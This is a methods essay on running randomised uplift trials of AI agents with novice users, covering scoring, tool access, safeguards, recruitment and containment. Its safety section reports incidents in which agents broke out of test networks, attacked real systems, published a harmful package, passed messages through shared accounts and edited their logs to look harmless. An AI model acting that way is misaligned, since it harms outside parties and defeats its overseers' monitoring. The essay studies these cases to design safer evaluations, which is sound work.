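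The method assumes that people whose sessions ended early would have done as well as those who carried on. That holds when a power cut ends the session, but usually not when the person gives up. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes game-like tests for AI agents, reports results from 486 members of the public who tried candidate versions. Their unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and their successful ones 8.1 minutes. People who were failing apparently stopped sooner, though some of them may have been short of time. Treating people who quit as if they had been interrupted would overstate how many of them would have succeeded.

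Researchers should therefore record why each session ended. Someone who gives up, or who submits a wrong result because the agent reported success, has failed and stays in the denominator until the end of the trial. Only interruptions unrelated to the person's progress, such as a broken server, count as censored. If there are no such interruptions, the success rate at any moment is the number of people who have succeeded so far divided by the number assigned to the arm. The denominator matters because completion rates can differ between conditions. In Becker and colleagues' study, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

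### Plotting success against time

Plotting the share of each arm that has succeeded over time gives more information than reporting only the success rate at the time limit. An agent arm might lead the internet arm by five percentage points after one hour and by 50 after eight. Researchers who stopped the trial after an hour would conclude that the agent barely helps. If the agent arm's curve is still rising steeply at the time limit, more time would probably have produced more successes, and the researchers should say that their estimate applies only to sessions of that length. If both curves have been flat for hours, longer sessions would add little.

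Published comparisons often lack these curves. In July 2026, METR observed that most benchmarks of AI research work report no human baseline, or only a score at eight or 40 hours. Zhang and colleagues did better in their biology trial, recording participants' scores and confidence at regular intervals and plotting both for each arm. In an agent trial, software can save the state of the work every 15 minutes, and researchers can score the copies afterwards without interrupting anyone or revealing whether the work is correct.

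When the outcome is a score, a faster arm may have done worse work, so the researchers should compare times at equal quality. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) did this for an agent that helps administrators manage the rules on who can log in to a company's systems. On one task, accuracy was 45% with the agent and 15% without it, a difference that raw times would not show. With accuracy held constant, people with the agent took 43% less time across four tasks. For tasks where answers were either right or wrong, the trial compared the time needed to get a correct answer.

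Sometimes nobody in the internet arm finishes because the task would take a beginner weeks. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating the time without AI and measuring only the time with it. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. It also estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks would cost about $10,000. This is much cheaper than paying people for 80-hour sessions. But the calculated time saving then depends heavily on the estimate, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For novices, who have never done the work, the estimate would be little more than a guess. It is more honest to report that nobody in the internet arm succeeded within the limit, and that the time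 saved is at least the limit minus the agent arm's time.

The researchers should draw the chart twice, once against active human time and once against calendar time, and set the limit on whichever clock the main analysis uses. If the limit is eight calendar hours but the chart shows active time, one unfinished session may stop at two active hours and another at seven. The sessions that stop early will often be the ones where the agent ran longest, perhaps because it was stuck. The interruptions are then related to progress, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate will be too high. A limit in active hours, like the one in METR's pilot, avoids this as long as few people reach the calendar deadline.

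## Choosing the model, the tools and the participants' training

Whether an agent finishes a task, and how quickly, depends on its tools and its user as well as its model. A model may fail at a task it could complete if its scaffold let it test its own code. A person who directs agents every day will probably get more out of one than someone who has never used one. If a report names only the model, readers don't know what the participants had to work with, and other researchers can't repeat the trial.

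### The agent as a package

Seven choices define the agent: the model version, the scaffold, the tools, the permissions, the spending cap, the number of agents each person may run, and the safeguards. A team should write all of them down before it recruits anyone.

The exact version matters because a developer can change a model without renaming it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. Researchers also have to decide whether participants may switch between models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover automated benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. According to the appendix, access to several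 models may improve participants' results, because they can ask one model to check another's work. A developer assessing a single model may have to limit participants to that model, which makes the trial less realistic.

The scaffold determines how much of each tool result goes back to the model, how long the agent can keep going and whether it can recover from a crash. Permissions determine what the agent can do without asking. If the agent needs approval for every command, the trial's outcome depends partly on the novice's patience in approving them. If it runs freely, the outcome is closer to what the agent would achieve alone.

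The spending cap limits how many failed runs a participant can pay for. With a cap of $60 and runs that cost $20, a novice gets three attempts, whether the agents run one after another or side by side. A cap of $600 would represent an attacker with more money than most amateurs have.

The specification sheet below describes an invented trial that uses a safe hacking exercise. A team can replace the examples with its own entries.

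| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of use, whether participants can switch | One fixed version, March to April, no switching |
| Scaffold | Name, version, settings, any instructions that participants can't see | Commercial coding agent, default settings |
| Tools | Everything the agent can operate | Command line and files on a practice machine, no web |
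| Permissions | Actions that need approval, and whether participants can turn approval off | Product default, participants may turn it off |
| Spending cap | Limit per participant, and who pays | $60, paid by the research team |
| Parallel agents | Most that one person may run | Three |
| Safeguards | The model's refusals, separate filters and account bans, each on or off | Refusals and filters on in one agent arm and off in the other, no bans in either |
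| Subject knowledge | Cut-off, and how staff check it | No course or job in security, low score on a practical test |
| Experience with AI | Cut-off or groups, and how staff check it | Anyone, randomised within two experience groups |
| Training | Length, content, which arms receive it | Two hours for everyone, before assignment |
| Installation | Who does it, and when staff step in | The participant, with help after an hour |
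| Staff support | Questions that staff may answer | Safety and broken equipment only |

If two arms differ in one row, the trial estimates the effect of that difference, but if they differ in several, it can estimate only the combined effect.

### A ladder of tool access

Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot, and a team can add them in steps. Each step below includes the abilities of the steps before it.

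| Rung | What the AI system does | What the novice still does | Who might have this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Explains and suggests | Every action | Someone with only a chatbot |
| Code execution | Writes and runs programs | Finds and supplies information from outside | Someone who already has access to the system or data they want to misuse |
| Browsing | Searches, reads and downloads | Opens accounts, pays, deals with people | An unskilled person working alone with a commercial agent |
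| Accounts and purchases, simulated by staff | Registers, places orders, writes to suppliers | Physical work | Someone whose main obstacle is getting supplies or services |
| Instrument or laboratory control | Sends instructions to machines | Loads and looks after the machines | An insider or customer of an automated laboratory |

Novices produce different work when an AI carries out the task than when it only advises them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of a game based on tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only high-level help with syntax. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Chatbot users understood their code better than agent users by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention.

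The browsing rung fits a kind of attacker who is known to exist. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) covers an analysis by OALABS, a group of security researchers, of more than 1,000 agent sessions on a server that one attacker had used. He often gave the agents vague, unskilled instructions and let them work out the rest. One successful attacker doesn't show how many others tried and failed, so a trial is still necessary.

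An agent that can browse may also find the answers to the researchers' tasks. A few participants in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues came across test questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection early on one task set. An agent could find such pages much faster than a person. Tasks for this rung should be new, or researchers should block the answer pages in every arm.

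When a task involves accounts or purchases, staff can play the outside parties so that no real order goes out. The agent fills in a form or writes an email, and a staff member replies as a supplier would, following a script that sets the delay, the price and the conditions for turning an order down. If staff approve every order, the trial will overstate what the agent can obtain. Active Site's trial left out this stage. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and the laboratory was already equipped. This simplification was reasonable in a trial of laboratory skills, but it removed an obstacle that an agent might help a person overcome.

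Testing all five rungs with 40 novices each would take 200 people, plus a control arm. Most teams should test novices at the rung that matches their threat model and, if resources allow, at the next one up. For computer-based tasks, agent-alone runs can give a rough idea of results at the other rungs.

### Physical tasks

Below the top rung, an agent can't do physical work, so it plans and interprets while the novice handles the materials. If the task is to dilute a food dye to a series of exact concentrations, the agent writes out the steps and calculates the volumes. The novice measures and mixes, then photographs the result or types in a reading. The agent compares the reading with the expected value and either moves on or proposes a correction.

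The agent's information about the experiment comes only from the novice. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with chatbots never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that participants might benefit from a tool that sends live video from the bench to the model. Such a tool would take away the novice's choice of what to show the model, so a trial with a fixed camera tests a different intervention from a trial in which people take their own photographs.

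An agent with instrument control can do some of the handwork through a machine such as a pipetting robot. Active Site's researchers caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the effect of models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. But few beginners working alone could get access to such equipment, so a team worried about them would learn more by spending its money on testing lower levels of tool access.

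### A product as sold and a version prepared by specialists

A trial of a public product with its default settings estimates present risk, meaning what people could do with it today. Sperisen and colleagues used such a product with plain prompts in RAND's re-test, though without novices. Specialists can often get more out of the same model by writing better instructions, adding tools, raising the spending cap and removing the safeguards. A trial of the improved model estimates what people might do later, once such improvements have spread.

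Suppose 10% of novices complete a safe exercise with the internet, 35% with the product as sold and 65% with the prepared version. The product's current uplift is 25 percentage points, and it could grow by another 30 points without a new model as people find better ways to use the existing one. A developer that saw these results might release the product and repeat the trial every few months, while a more cautious developer would act as if 65% of novices could already complete the exercise with the product.

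The prepared version gives only a rough upper bound. A few specialists work on it for some weeks, while thousands of users may experiment with the product for years and get better results. The prepared version may even do worse than the product, because commercial interfaces are usually easier for beginners to use. McCaslin and colleagues advise researchers to test any custom interface rigorously before the study. If a few novices do better with the ordinary product in a pilot, the prepared version is not yet an upper bound.

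The distinction matters less when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then remove the safeguards and build a new scaffold, and McCaslin and colleagues note that such releases are often irreversible. The prepared version is the better guide when deciding whether to publish the weights, even if few people could use it at release.

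### Refusals and safeguards

A novice may fail because the model can't do the task or because it refuses to, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two. In the chatbot trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and uplift depended on the model's ability, its safeguards and how well each participant reworded a request.

Researchers can test an agent with safeguards on to estimate what customers could do with the product, or with safeguards off to estimate what people could do after getting round them. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet, 25% with a safeguarded agent and 60% with an unrestricted one. The safeguards then remove 35 of the 50 percentage points of uplift, but only until someone publishes a reliable way past them. The attacker whose sessions OALABS analysed easily bypassed most of the agents' guardrails.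 McCaslin and colleagues note that publishing only the results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once people found a way round them.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a three-arm trial in 2024 with 30 experts and two versions of Claude 3. One version was "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to comply without the normal refusals. Anthropic found no significant uplift, but if the arms were equal in size, each had only ten people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

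If a team reports only that it used models with "safeguards off", readers also can't tell which safeguards it removed. A model may decline a request because of its training, a separate filter called a classifier may block the exchange, or the company may ban the account. Active Site's researchers used models without the classifiers, but the models themselves could still have refused requests.

Safeguards react to requests that look dangerous, so a harmless proxy task may never trigger them. If the task is to combine sales records, novices would meet no refusals, and the arms with and without safeguards would do equally well even if the safeguards would have stopped everyone on the dangerous task. Trials with harmless proxy tasks can therefore measure uplift from an unrestricted agent but not the protection that safeguards give, which specialists should test separately. In hacking exercises,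 safeguards may instead block a harmless task, because an attack on a practice server can look like an attack on a real one.

Novices can't be relied on to notice a refusal. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a model may give a harmless but unhelpful answer instead of declining openly, and an agent could do the same halfway through a long run. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm despite the safeguards, but a beginner may not know what a model has withheld. Reviewers who read the logs can identify refusals more reliably than novices can, and can record what the participant did next.

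How researchers score refusals also affects the agent-alone comparison. On one of their task sets, Zhang and colleagues gave a model working alone a zero whenever it refused. A person can reword a request after a refusal, but an agent working alone from a fixed instruction can't rely on anyone to do so. Counting refusals as failures can therefore make a novice's persistence look like skill at the task.

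### Who counts as a novice

Researchers have used the word "novice" for people with very different backgrounds. Active Site accepted volunteers with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, but half of them came from the biological sciences. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds. For the coding and agentic tasks, they recruited 47 people who were new to biology but had technical or scientific backgrounds and could program in Python. Programming experience may matter more than biology experience when a person has to direct an agent.

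A trial needs separate cut-offs for knowledge of the subject and experience with AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A team that recruits only people who have never used AI will therefore probably underestimate what most of the public could do, and a team that recruits only enthusiasts will probably overestimate it.

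Asking volunteers to describe their own skills is a weak way to screen them, partly because people judge themselves by different standards. Specific questions work better, such as which courses they have taken, or which AI tools they used in the past month and what for. Staff can add a short practical test of the subject, using material the trial doesn't cover so that the test doesn't prepare volunteers for the trial. They can check AI skills by asking each volunteer to complete a small, harmless job with an agent that makes one planted mistake. A volunteer who wants a paid place could still pretend to know less than they do, so staff should also check education and work history.

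General ability matters too. In Active Site's internet arm, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at one of the main laboratory tasks (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio in the AI arm was similar (1.84) but not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues recommend collecting these scores along with education, subject background and AI experience, and stating exactly how the study defined a novice. They also warn that participants drawn from an AI company's own staff may have more technical skill than many attackers and may help one another.

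Recruiting only volunteers with similar AI experience would be slow. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest grouping volunteers by experience and randomising within each group. This prevents most of the experienced users from ending up in one arm by chance, and if the groups are large enough, the researchers can estimate uplift separately for beginners and regular users.

### One novice with an agent framework

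A participant described as a novice can have considerable related experience. The novice in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* was a computer science student with about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. She had taken one university course in cybersecurity but had never entered a hacking competition. For almost a year she worked with Cybersecurity AI, an open-source framework that connects language models to security tools. It ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are much weaker than current models.

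After practising on other competition problems, she attempted five challenges from a national Austrian competition. The researchers compared her results with those that competitors reported in an online survey.

| Challenge | Competitors who solved it | Competitors' average time | Student's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program exploitation, beginner | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Web, easy | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
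| Miscellaneous, easy | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| Cryptography, medium | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Reverse engineering, hard | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

She solved four of the five. Her slowest success was on the beginner challenge, where the framework couldn't operate a debugging tool correctly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She tried many more approaches than the competitors (19 on that challenge, compared with their average of about four) but spent less time on each.

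These results place her among intermediate competitors on several challenges, but they don't establish that the agent was the reason. Her technical background might explain much of her performance, and she had months of practice with the framework before the comparison. The framework's developers had also given the researchers early access and documentation. The competitors volunteered for the survey and estimated their own times, and only four had tried each of the two hardest challenges. They also weren't a comparison group without AI, since 55% said they used it to automate tasks and 10% used agents.

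The student's account is perhaps more informative. She wrote that before the study she hadn't known how or where to start, and that the framework gave her an overview of possible approaches. This resembles the early boost that novices got from chatbots in RAND's trial. Her co-author had supervised the work as a bachelor's thesis and also analysed these reflections, so another reader might have drawn different themes from them. A larger trial could test whether the framework helps novices get started by recording how long those in each arm take to make their first serious attempt.

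### How much training to give

Most of the researchers McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants should have some AI training or experience in a trial meant to find the most a model can contribute. Many had seen participants underuse AI, for example because they didn't know they could upload photographs of their experiments. Others had seen participants overuse it because they forgot they could still search the internet themselves.

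Overusing an agent can also mean letting it repeat a failed approach. SecurityBrief UK reports that in Hack The Box's competition, weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box linked this to limited oversight and fluency with the tools, but also reported that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Agents may have helped weaker teams solve more challenges while slowing them down, but without random assignment neither difference is a reliable estimate of uplift.

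Training could reduce these mistakes. A useful session would teach participants to stop an agent after it has failed the same way several times, to ask it for a test of its result, and to start over with a clearer instruction. The examples should be unrelated to the trial's task, or the training will also teach the subject matter.

All arms should receive the same training. If only the agent arm gets it, any subject knowledge it conveys will count as uplift. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour introduction before assigning the arms. It included practice on features such as image analysis but no examples from the study. Afterwards, participants' use of the models still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (small units of text) per person. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task for which the researchers tested this relationship.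 The researchers suggest that effective use may take more skill than participants had developed during the training and the study.

The right amount of training depends on whether the decision concerns present or later risk. For present risk, participants should get only what a new customer gets, such as the product's own tutorial. For later risk, they need days or weeks of practice with agents on unrelated tasks. A team with enough money could randomly assign participants in the agent arm to a short introduction or a week of practice. The difference in success rates would show how much uplift might grow as people get used to agents, which can't be learned by testing a stronger model on beginners.

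### Installation and staff support

Some beginners may still fail to install an agent, so a team interested in present risk should have participants install it themselves as part of the task, with whatever help they could find at home, including a chatbot for those in the agent arm. If someone hasn't succeeded after a set time, staff can install it and record that they did.

Suppose 28 of 40 novices install the agent unaided and 18 of them complete the exercise. Staff install it for the other 12, and six of those succeed. The success rate is 45% (18 of 40) if installation counts as part of the task and 60% (24 of 40) if it doesn't. The first rate is the better estimate of what novices could do alone, while the second is closer to what they could do if installation became trivial or a friend helped with it. Researchers who give everyone a working agent can report only the second rate.

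Staff need a written list of what they may say to participants. Active Site's participants received safety training but no information about the laboratory equipment and no technical help. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask outsiders. In an agent trial, staff could repair a broken computer, reset a password or stop an unsafe action. They shouldn't say whether a result looks right, whether to trust the agent or which tool to try next. A fixed reply, such as "I can't advise on that", is safer than letting each staff member decide how much to hint.

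The hardest case for staff is an agent that seems to have stopped. Recognising a hung process takes some skill, and a staff member who tells a novice to restart it is supplying that skill. Staff can avoid this by checking only the equipment that the researchers provide. If the practice server or the network has failed, they fix it and give the participant back the lost time. If both are working, the participant has to decide whether to wait, interrupt the agent or start again.

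## Safety controls while the agent is running

In a chatbot trial, the main hazard is that participants leave with dangerous knowledge. An agent can also act, so a mistake during a session can harm people outside the trial. The participant may not notice, because a novice can't easily tell a routine command from an attack on somebody's real server.

In 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside people or systems during tests of hacking ability. No novices took part in these tests, and the testers had switched off some of the public products' safeguards. The figures below come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

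| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the outside | Testers had given them internet access to download tools | A setup error left the internet open, although the instructions said there was none | Agents broke through a shared service meant for installing software |
| What happened | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Break-ins at three organisations, in six of 141,006 runs | A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
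| Time until the testers noticed | Three days after the first action | About three months after the earliest incident | About a week after the break-in |
| How they noticed | General network monitoring | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about their own systems, then contact with Hugging Face |

These rates are a poor guide to what a trial should expect. About 8% of AISI's runs went out of bounds, compared with about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's, but the two organisations used different tasks and settings. The model also mattered, as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, accounted for nine of AISI's ten out-of-bounds runs. Even a low rate adds up over a whole trial. If each agent session had a 1% chance of going out of bounds, a trial with 40 sessions would have a 33% chance of at least one doing so.

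### Harmless tasks on a closed network

The first control is the choice of task. A proxy task is safe but needs skills similar to those the dangerous task needs. Using one limits what participants can learn and what a successful agent can do, but makes the trial somewhat less realistic. The agent can still cause harm while working on a safe task. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task in a training run. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access, so it tried to break through one of the few services it could reach.

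AISI found a similar fault in some of its own runs, where the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Other agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to complete the task, so making a task solvable reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Someone on the team should complete each task using the intended method, on the machines participants will use, and repeat this after every change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests using agents as extra participants in pilot studies. That could expose unintended shortcuts at little expense, provided the pilot has the same controls as the trial.

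Invented names need checking too. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real website.

The task should run on a closed network with no internet access, with copies of everything the agent needs, such as software packages, email and the website it has to attack. When Anthropic used a test environment from the contractor Irregular, neither company knew that the environment had internet access. Before the first session, someone who didn't build the network should try to get out of it from the agent's machine, and the team should repeat this test whenever a setting changes.

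A network that is meant to be closed can still have a way out. The agents at OpenAI had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service that did, and they found a previously unknown flaw in that service. Loading the packages beforehand and disconnecting the service removes that route. If the agent's model runs on its developer's computers, one connection has to stay open for that traffic and should carry nothing else. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network isolation around its riskiest work, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out.

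Keeping the agent off the internet is harder in uplift trials because the control arm needs web access. One arrangement gives every participant a laptop for searching the web by hand and a separate practice machine on a closed network, where the task takes place. The agent runs only on the practice machine, and participants type in anything they want to bring across from the laptop. The agent can't browse the web in this setup, so the trial will probably understate what an agent with web access would add.

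A large stored collection of web pages would restore some of that ability. Giving the agent read-only access to live pages is riskier than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents used a service meant for controlled browsing to write to outside websites.

Agents should also have no access to real accounts or real money. In one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with a public software library. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider, opened an account and published a harmful package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

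An agent may ask for a password or card number, and a novice may supply a real one. Staff should issue accounts created only for the trial and keep participants' own phones and cards out of the room. Every session also needs its own credentials, because agents can communicate through a shared account. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to one service, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

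### Approval, monitoring and stopping

Novices may approve commands they don't understand, so when approvals are meant to protect people outside the trial, a specialist needs to see each request and be able to refuse it. On a closed network, the specialist has to review only the few actions that could affect something outside it, and the agent can do everything else without approval.

Written limits don't reliably keep agents away from real targets. Anthropic thinks its agents probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI also hadn't told its agents to stay off real targets. But Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in a later review by the two organisations, Mythos 5 carried on even after being told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

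When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The replays began when the attack was already close, so 83% is not the rate for whole sessions. But the gap between models shows that a team can't assume its chosen model will behave like another.

Researchers have even less control over the wording in a trial with novices, because the participants write most of it. A novice who tells the agent "it's only an exercise, try anything" may undo a careful instruction. Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Researchers should state the limits accurately in the hidden instructions and enforce them through the network.

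A specialist should also watch the sessions as they run. AISI's alert came from general monitoring of its network after the data had left, and AISI concluded that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The specialist should work in another room, with a live list of the agent's actions and automatic alerts for unusual ones. No one can read everything that several agents produce, so the specialist needs the alerts to decide what to read first.

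OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company reached that conclusion knowing what the system needed to catch.

Alerts help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service they were misusing. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again a day later. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

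Thirty minutes is too long for a trial, given how much damage the harmful package did in an hour. The specialist should be able to freeze the agent at once, investigate, and then either resume or end the session. Freezing saves the agent's state and stops the participant's clock, so a false alarm costs little. The specialist shouldn't need permission from the study's leader, who has an interest in finishing on schedule. A written list of triggers removes some of the pressure of deciding in the moment:

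- any traffic that leaves the closed network;
- any attempt to contact a real person or to use an account that staff didn't issue;
- any attempt to reach another participant's session;
- any change to the monitoring, the logs or the scoring program.

If an agent gets out, every session should stop, because the others share the same network and may share the same fault. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity about two months later. Recruited volunteers may not wait that long, so a trial may have to end early. Randomising in small blocks, such as groups of six with two people in each of three arms, keeps the arms nearly equal in size if that happens.

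### Starting clean and keeping the record

RAND's re-test had already shown that an agent can benefit from what an earlier one left on a target. In the 2026 incidents, agents also benefited from what earlier ones had left outside the target. An agent in AISI's tests left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model recovered security keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access.

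Besides restoring the practice server between sessions, staff should delete accounts, shared files, stored packages and the agent's memory. Ideally, they should build each session's environment from a clean copy and destroy it afterwards. They can check the reset by planting a harmless marker file in one session and searching for it in the next. If the marker turns up, the leak threatens both safety and the trial's statistical analysis.

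The logs also need protection from the agent. When someone publicly challenged one of AISI's agents, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The system should record each action directly on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The logs may contain working attack steps as well as a participant's messages and mistakes, so few people should have access to them after the session. Scorers need only the final submission, while the specialist and the reviewers who check for exploits need the full record.

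Researchers have to decide how long to keep a trial's records. Anthropic found incidents from April only because it still had the transcripts in July. But storing participants' words for longer increases the risk to their privacy. Paskov and colleagues deleted their interview recordings once they had made anonymous transcripts. A trial can similarly remove names and personal details early and keep the agent's actions and the network settings for a year or more.

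### What the controls do to the result

A real attacker has no specialist refusing requests, so any control used during a session may change its outcome. Researchers need to know by how much.

The simplest effect of reviewing requests is delay. If a specialist takes two minutes to review each request, an agent that makes 30 requests loses an hour of an eight-hour session, while a novice in the internet arm who makes three loses six minutes. The same rule therefore delays some arms more than others. Stopping the clock during reviews corrects for this, as long as the participant can't use the pause to plan.

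A novice who sees that staff have blocked a command learns that the agent was doing something drastic, and perhaps that it was on the wrong track. As with staff replies to questions, a fixed message is safest, such as "This action is not available in this environment". The software should show this message in every arm, including to participants in the internet arm who try the same action by hand.

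The log should record each request, the waiting time, the decision, and what the agent and participant did next. Researchers can then estimate how much a refusal hindered the task by replaying the session from just before it, much as they would to estimate how much a participant's message helped. A simulated service grants the request in half the replays, and the refusal stands in the other half.

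Comparing sessions that had refusals with sessions that had none would give a misleading picture of the gates' effect, because struggling agents probably make more unusual requests and their sessions would go worse whatever the gate did. A team with enough participants could instead randomise the gates, requiring approval for every command in half of the agent arm and only for actions that might reach outside the network in the other half. The closed network protects outsiders in both halves.

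Monitoring can change how participants behave. If they know a specialist is following the session, they may assume that someone else will catch the agent's mistakes, or they may be more careful than they would be at home. Researchers should describe the monitoring to every arm in the same way. This keeps the comparison fair, but participants will still behave differently from people working alone.

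### Scoring a stopped session

If the specialist ends a session because the agent tried to leave the network, nobody knows whether the participant would have succeeded. Suppose this happens to six of the 40 novices in an agent arm, and 20 of the other 34 succeed. In two of the six stopped sessions, the work already met the standard for success, but the participant hadn't yet submitted it. In the internet arm, 10% succeed and no session stops early.

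| Rule for the six sessions | Success rate in the agent arm | Uplift over the internet | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% (20 of 40) | 40 points | None of the six would have succeeded |
| Success so far | 55% (22 of 40) | 45 points | The four unfinished sessions would have failed |
| Censored | About 59%, if the stops came early | 49 points | The six would have done as well as the rest |
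| All successes | 65% (26 of 40) | 55 points | All six would have succeeded |

Treating the stopped sessions as censored, as if a power cut had ended them, is hard to defend because the agent's own behaviour caused the stop. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. If so, the stopped agents were more likely than the others to be stuck. But counting all the stopped sessions as failures is no safer, because outside a trial nobody would have intervened, and an agent that breaks rules may reach its goal by doing so.

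The best main rule is probably to score the work as it stood when the session stopped, because that uses only what happened. The researchers should also publish the 50% and 65% figures as lower and upper limits. If a release decision would change between those limits, the trial is inconclusive, and the team would need to repeat it with controls that block a single action and let the session continue.

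The right response to a stop depends on its cause. After a false alarm, staff can restore the saved state and return the lost time, and should treat the session as censored only if the restoration fails. A participant who deliberately directs the agent at an outside system has broken the rules, and the main analysis should count that session as a failure instead of dropping it. Researchers should publish the number of stops in each arm and the reason for each stop, since how often agents leave their limits under a novice's direction is itself a finding.

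### Ethics review, consent and liability

Ethics boards usually ask how a study might affect its participants, but a trial with agents can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as the open-source maintainer whom one of AISI's agents tried to trick with fake identities. The ethics application should therefore include the containment plan, the list of triggers and the names of the people who can stop a session. Few boards will have a member who can judge a network diagram, so the team should offer an independent specialist. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends advisory boards of domain and scientific experts for studies with security concerns, mainly to review what is safe to publish. Such a board could also review the containment plan.

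Consent forms should tell participants that the agent may do things nobody asked for, that staff will record the session and may stop it, and that stopping it won't reduce their pay. They should also explain what happens if someone withdraws. Staff have to shut the agent down immediately when that happens, because it can keep working after its user has left the room. A detailed warning about rogue agents could make participants unusually watchful, but leaving out the risk would be wrong. Giving every participant the same warning before randomisation is an acceptable compromise.

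Legal liability for what an agent does under a participant's direction will depend on the country and the facts. The moral case for protecting the participant is strong, because the research team chose the model, decided which safeguards to remove and built the network, while the novice may not have understood the command that did the damage. The sponsor should promise in writing to cover claims that arise when participants follow the trial's rules, and check that its insurance covers harm caused by an AI agent. The consent form can't settle who is liable, because an outside organisation that suffers damage never signed it.

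After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein wrote that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A team that now runs agents without containment would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

Contracts with suppliers matter for the same reason. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but it is handling the repairs as if it were responsible. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, security testers already know how to write down targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, and rules for keeping or destroying evidence. It argues that contracts should also entitle customers to learn, months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty setup. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, so a fault at one supplier can affect several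 studies.

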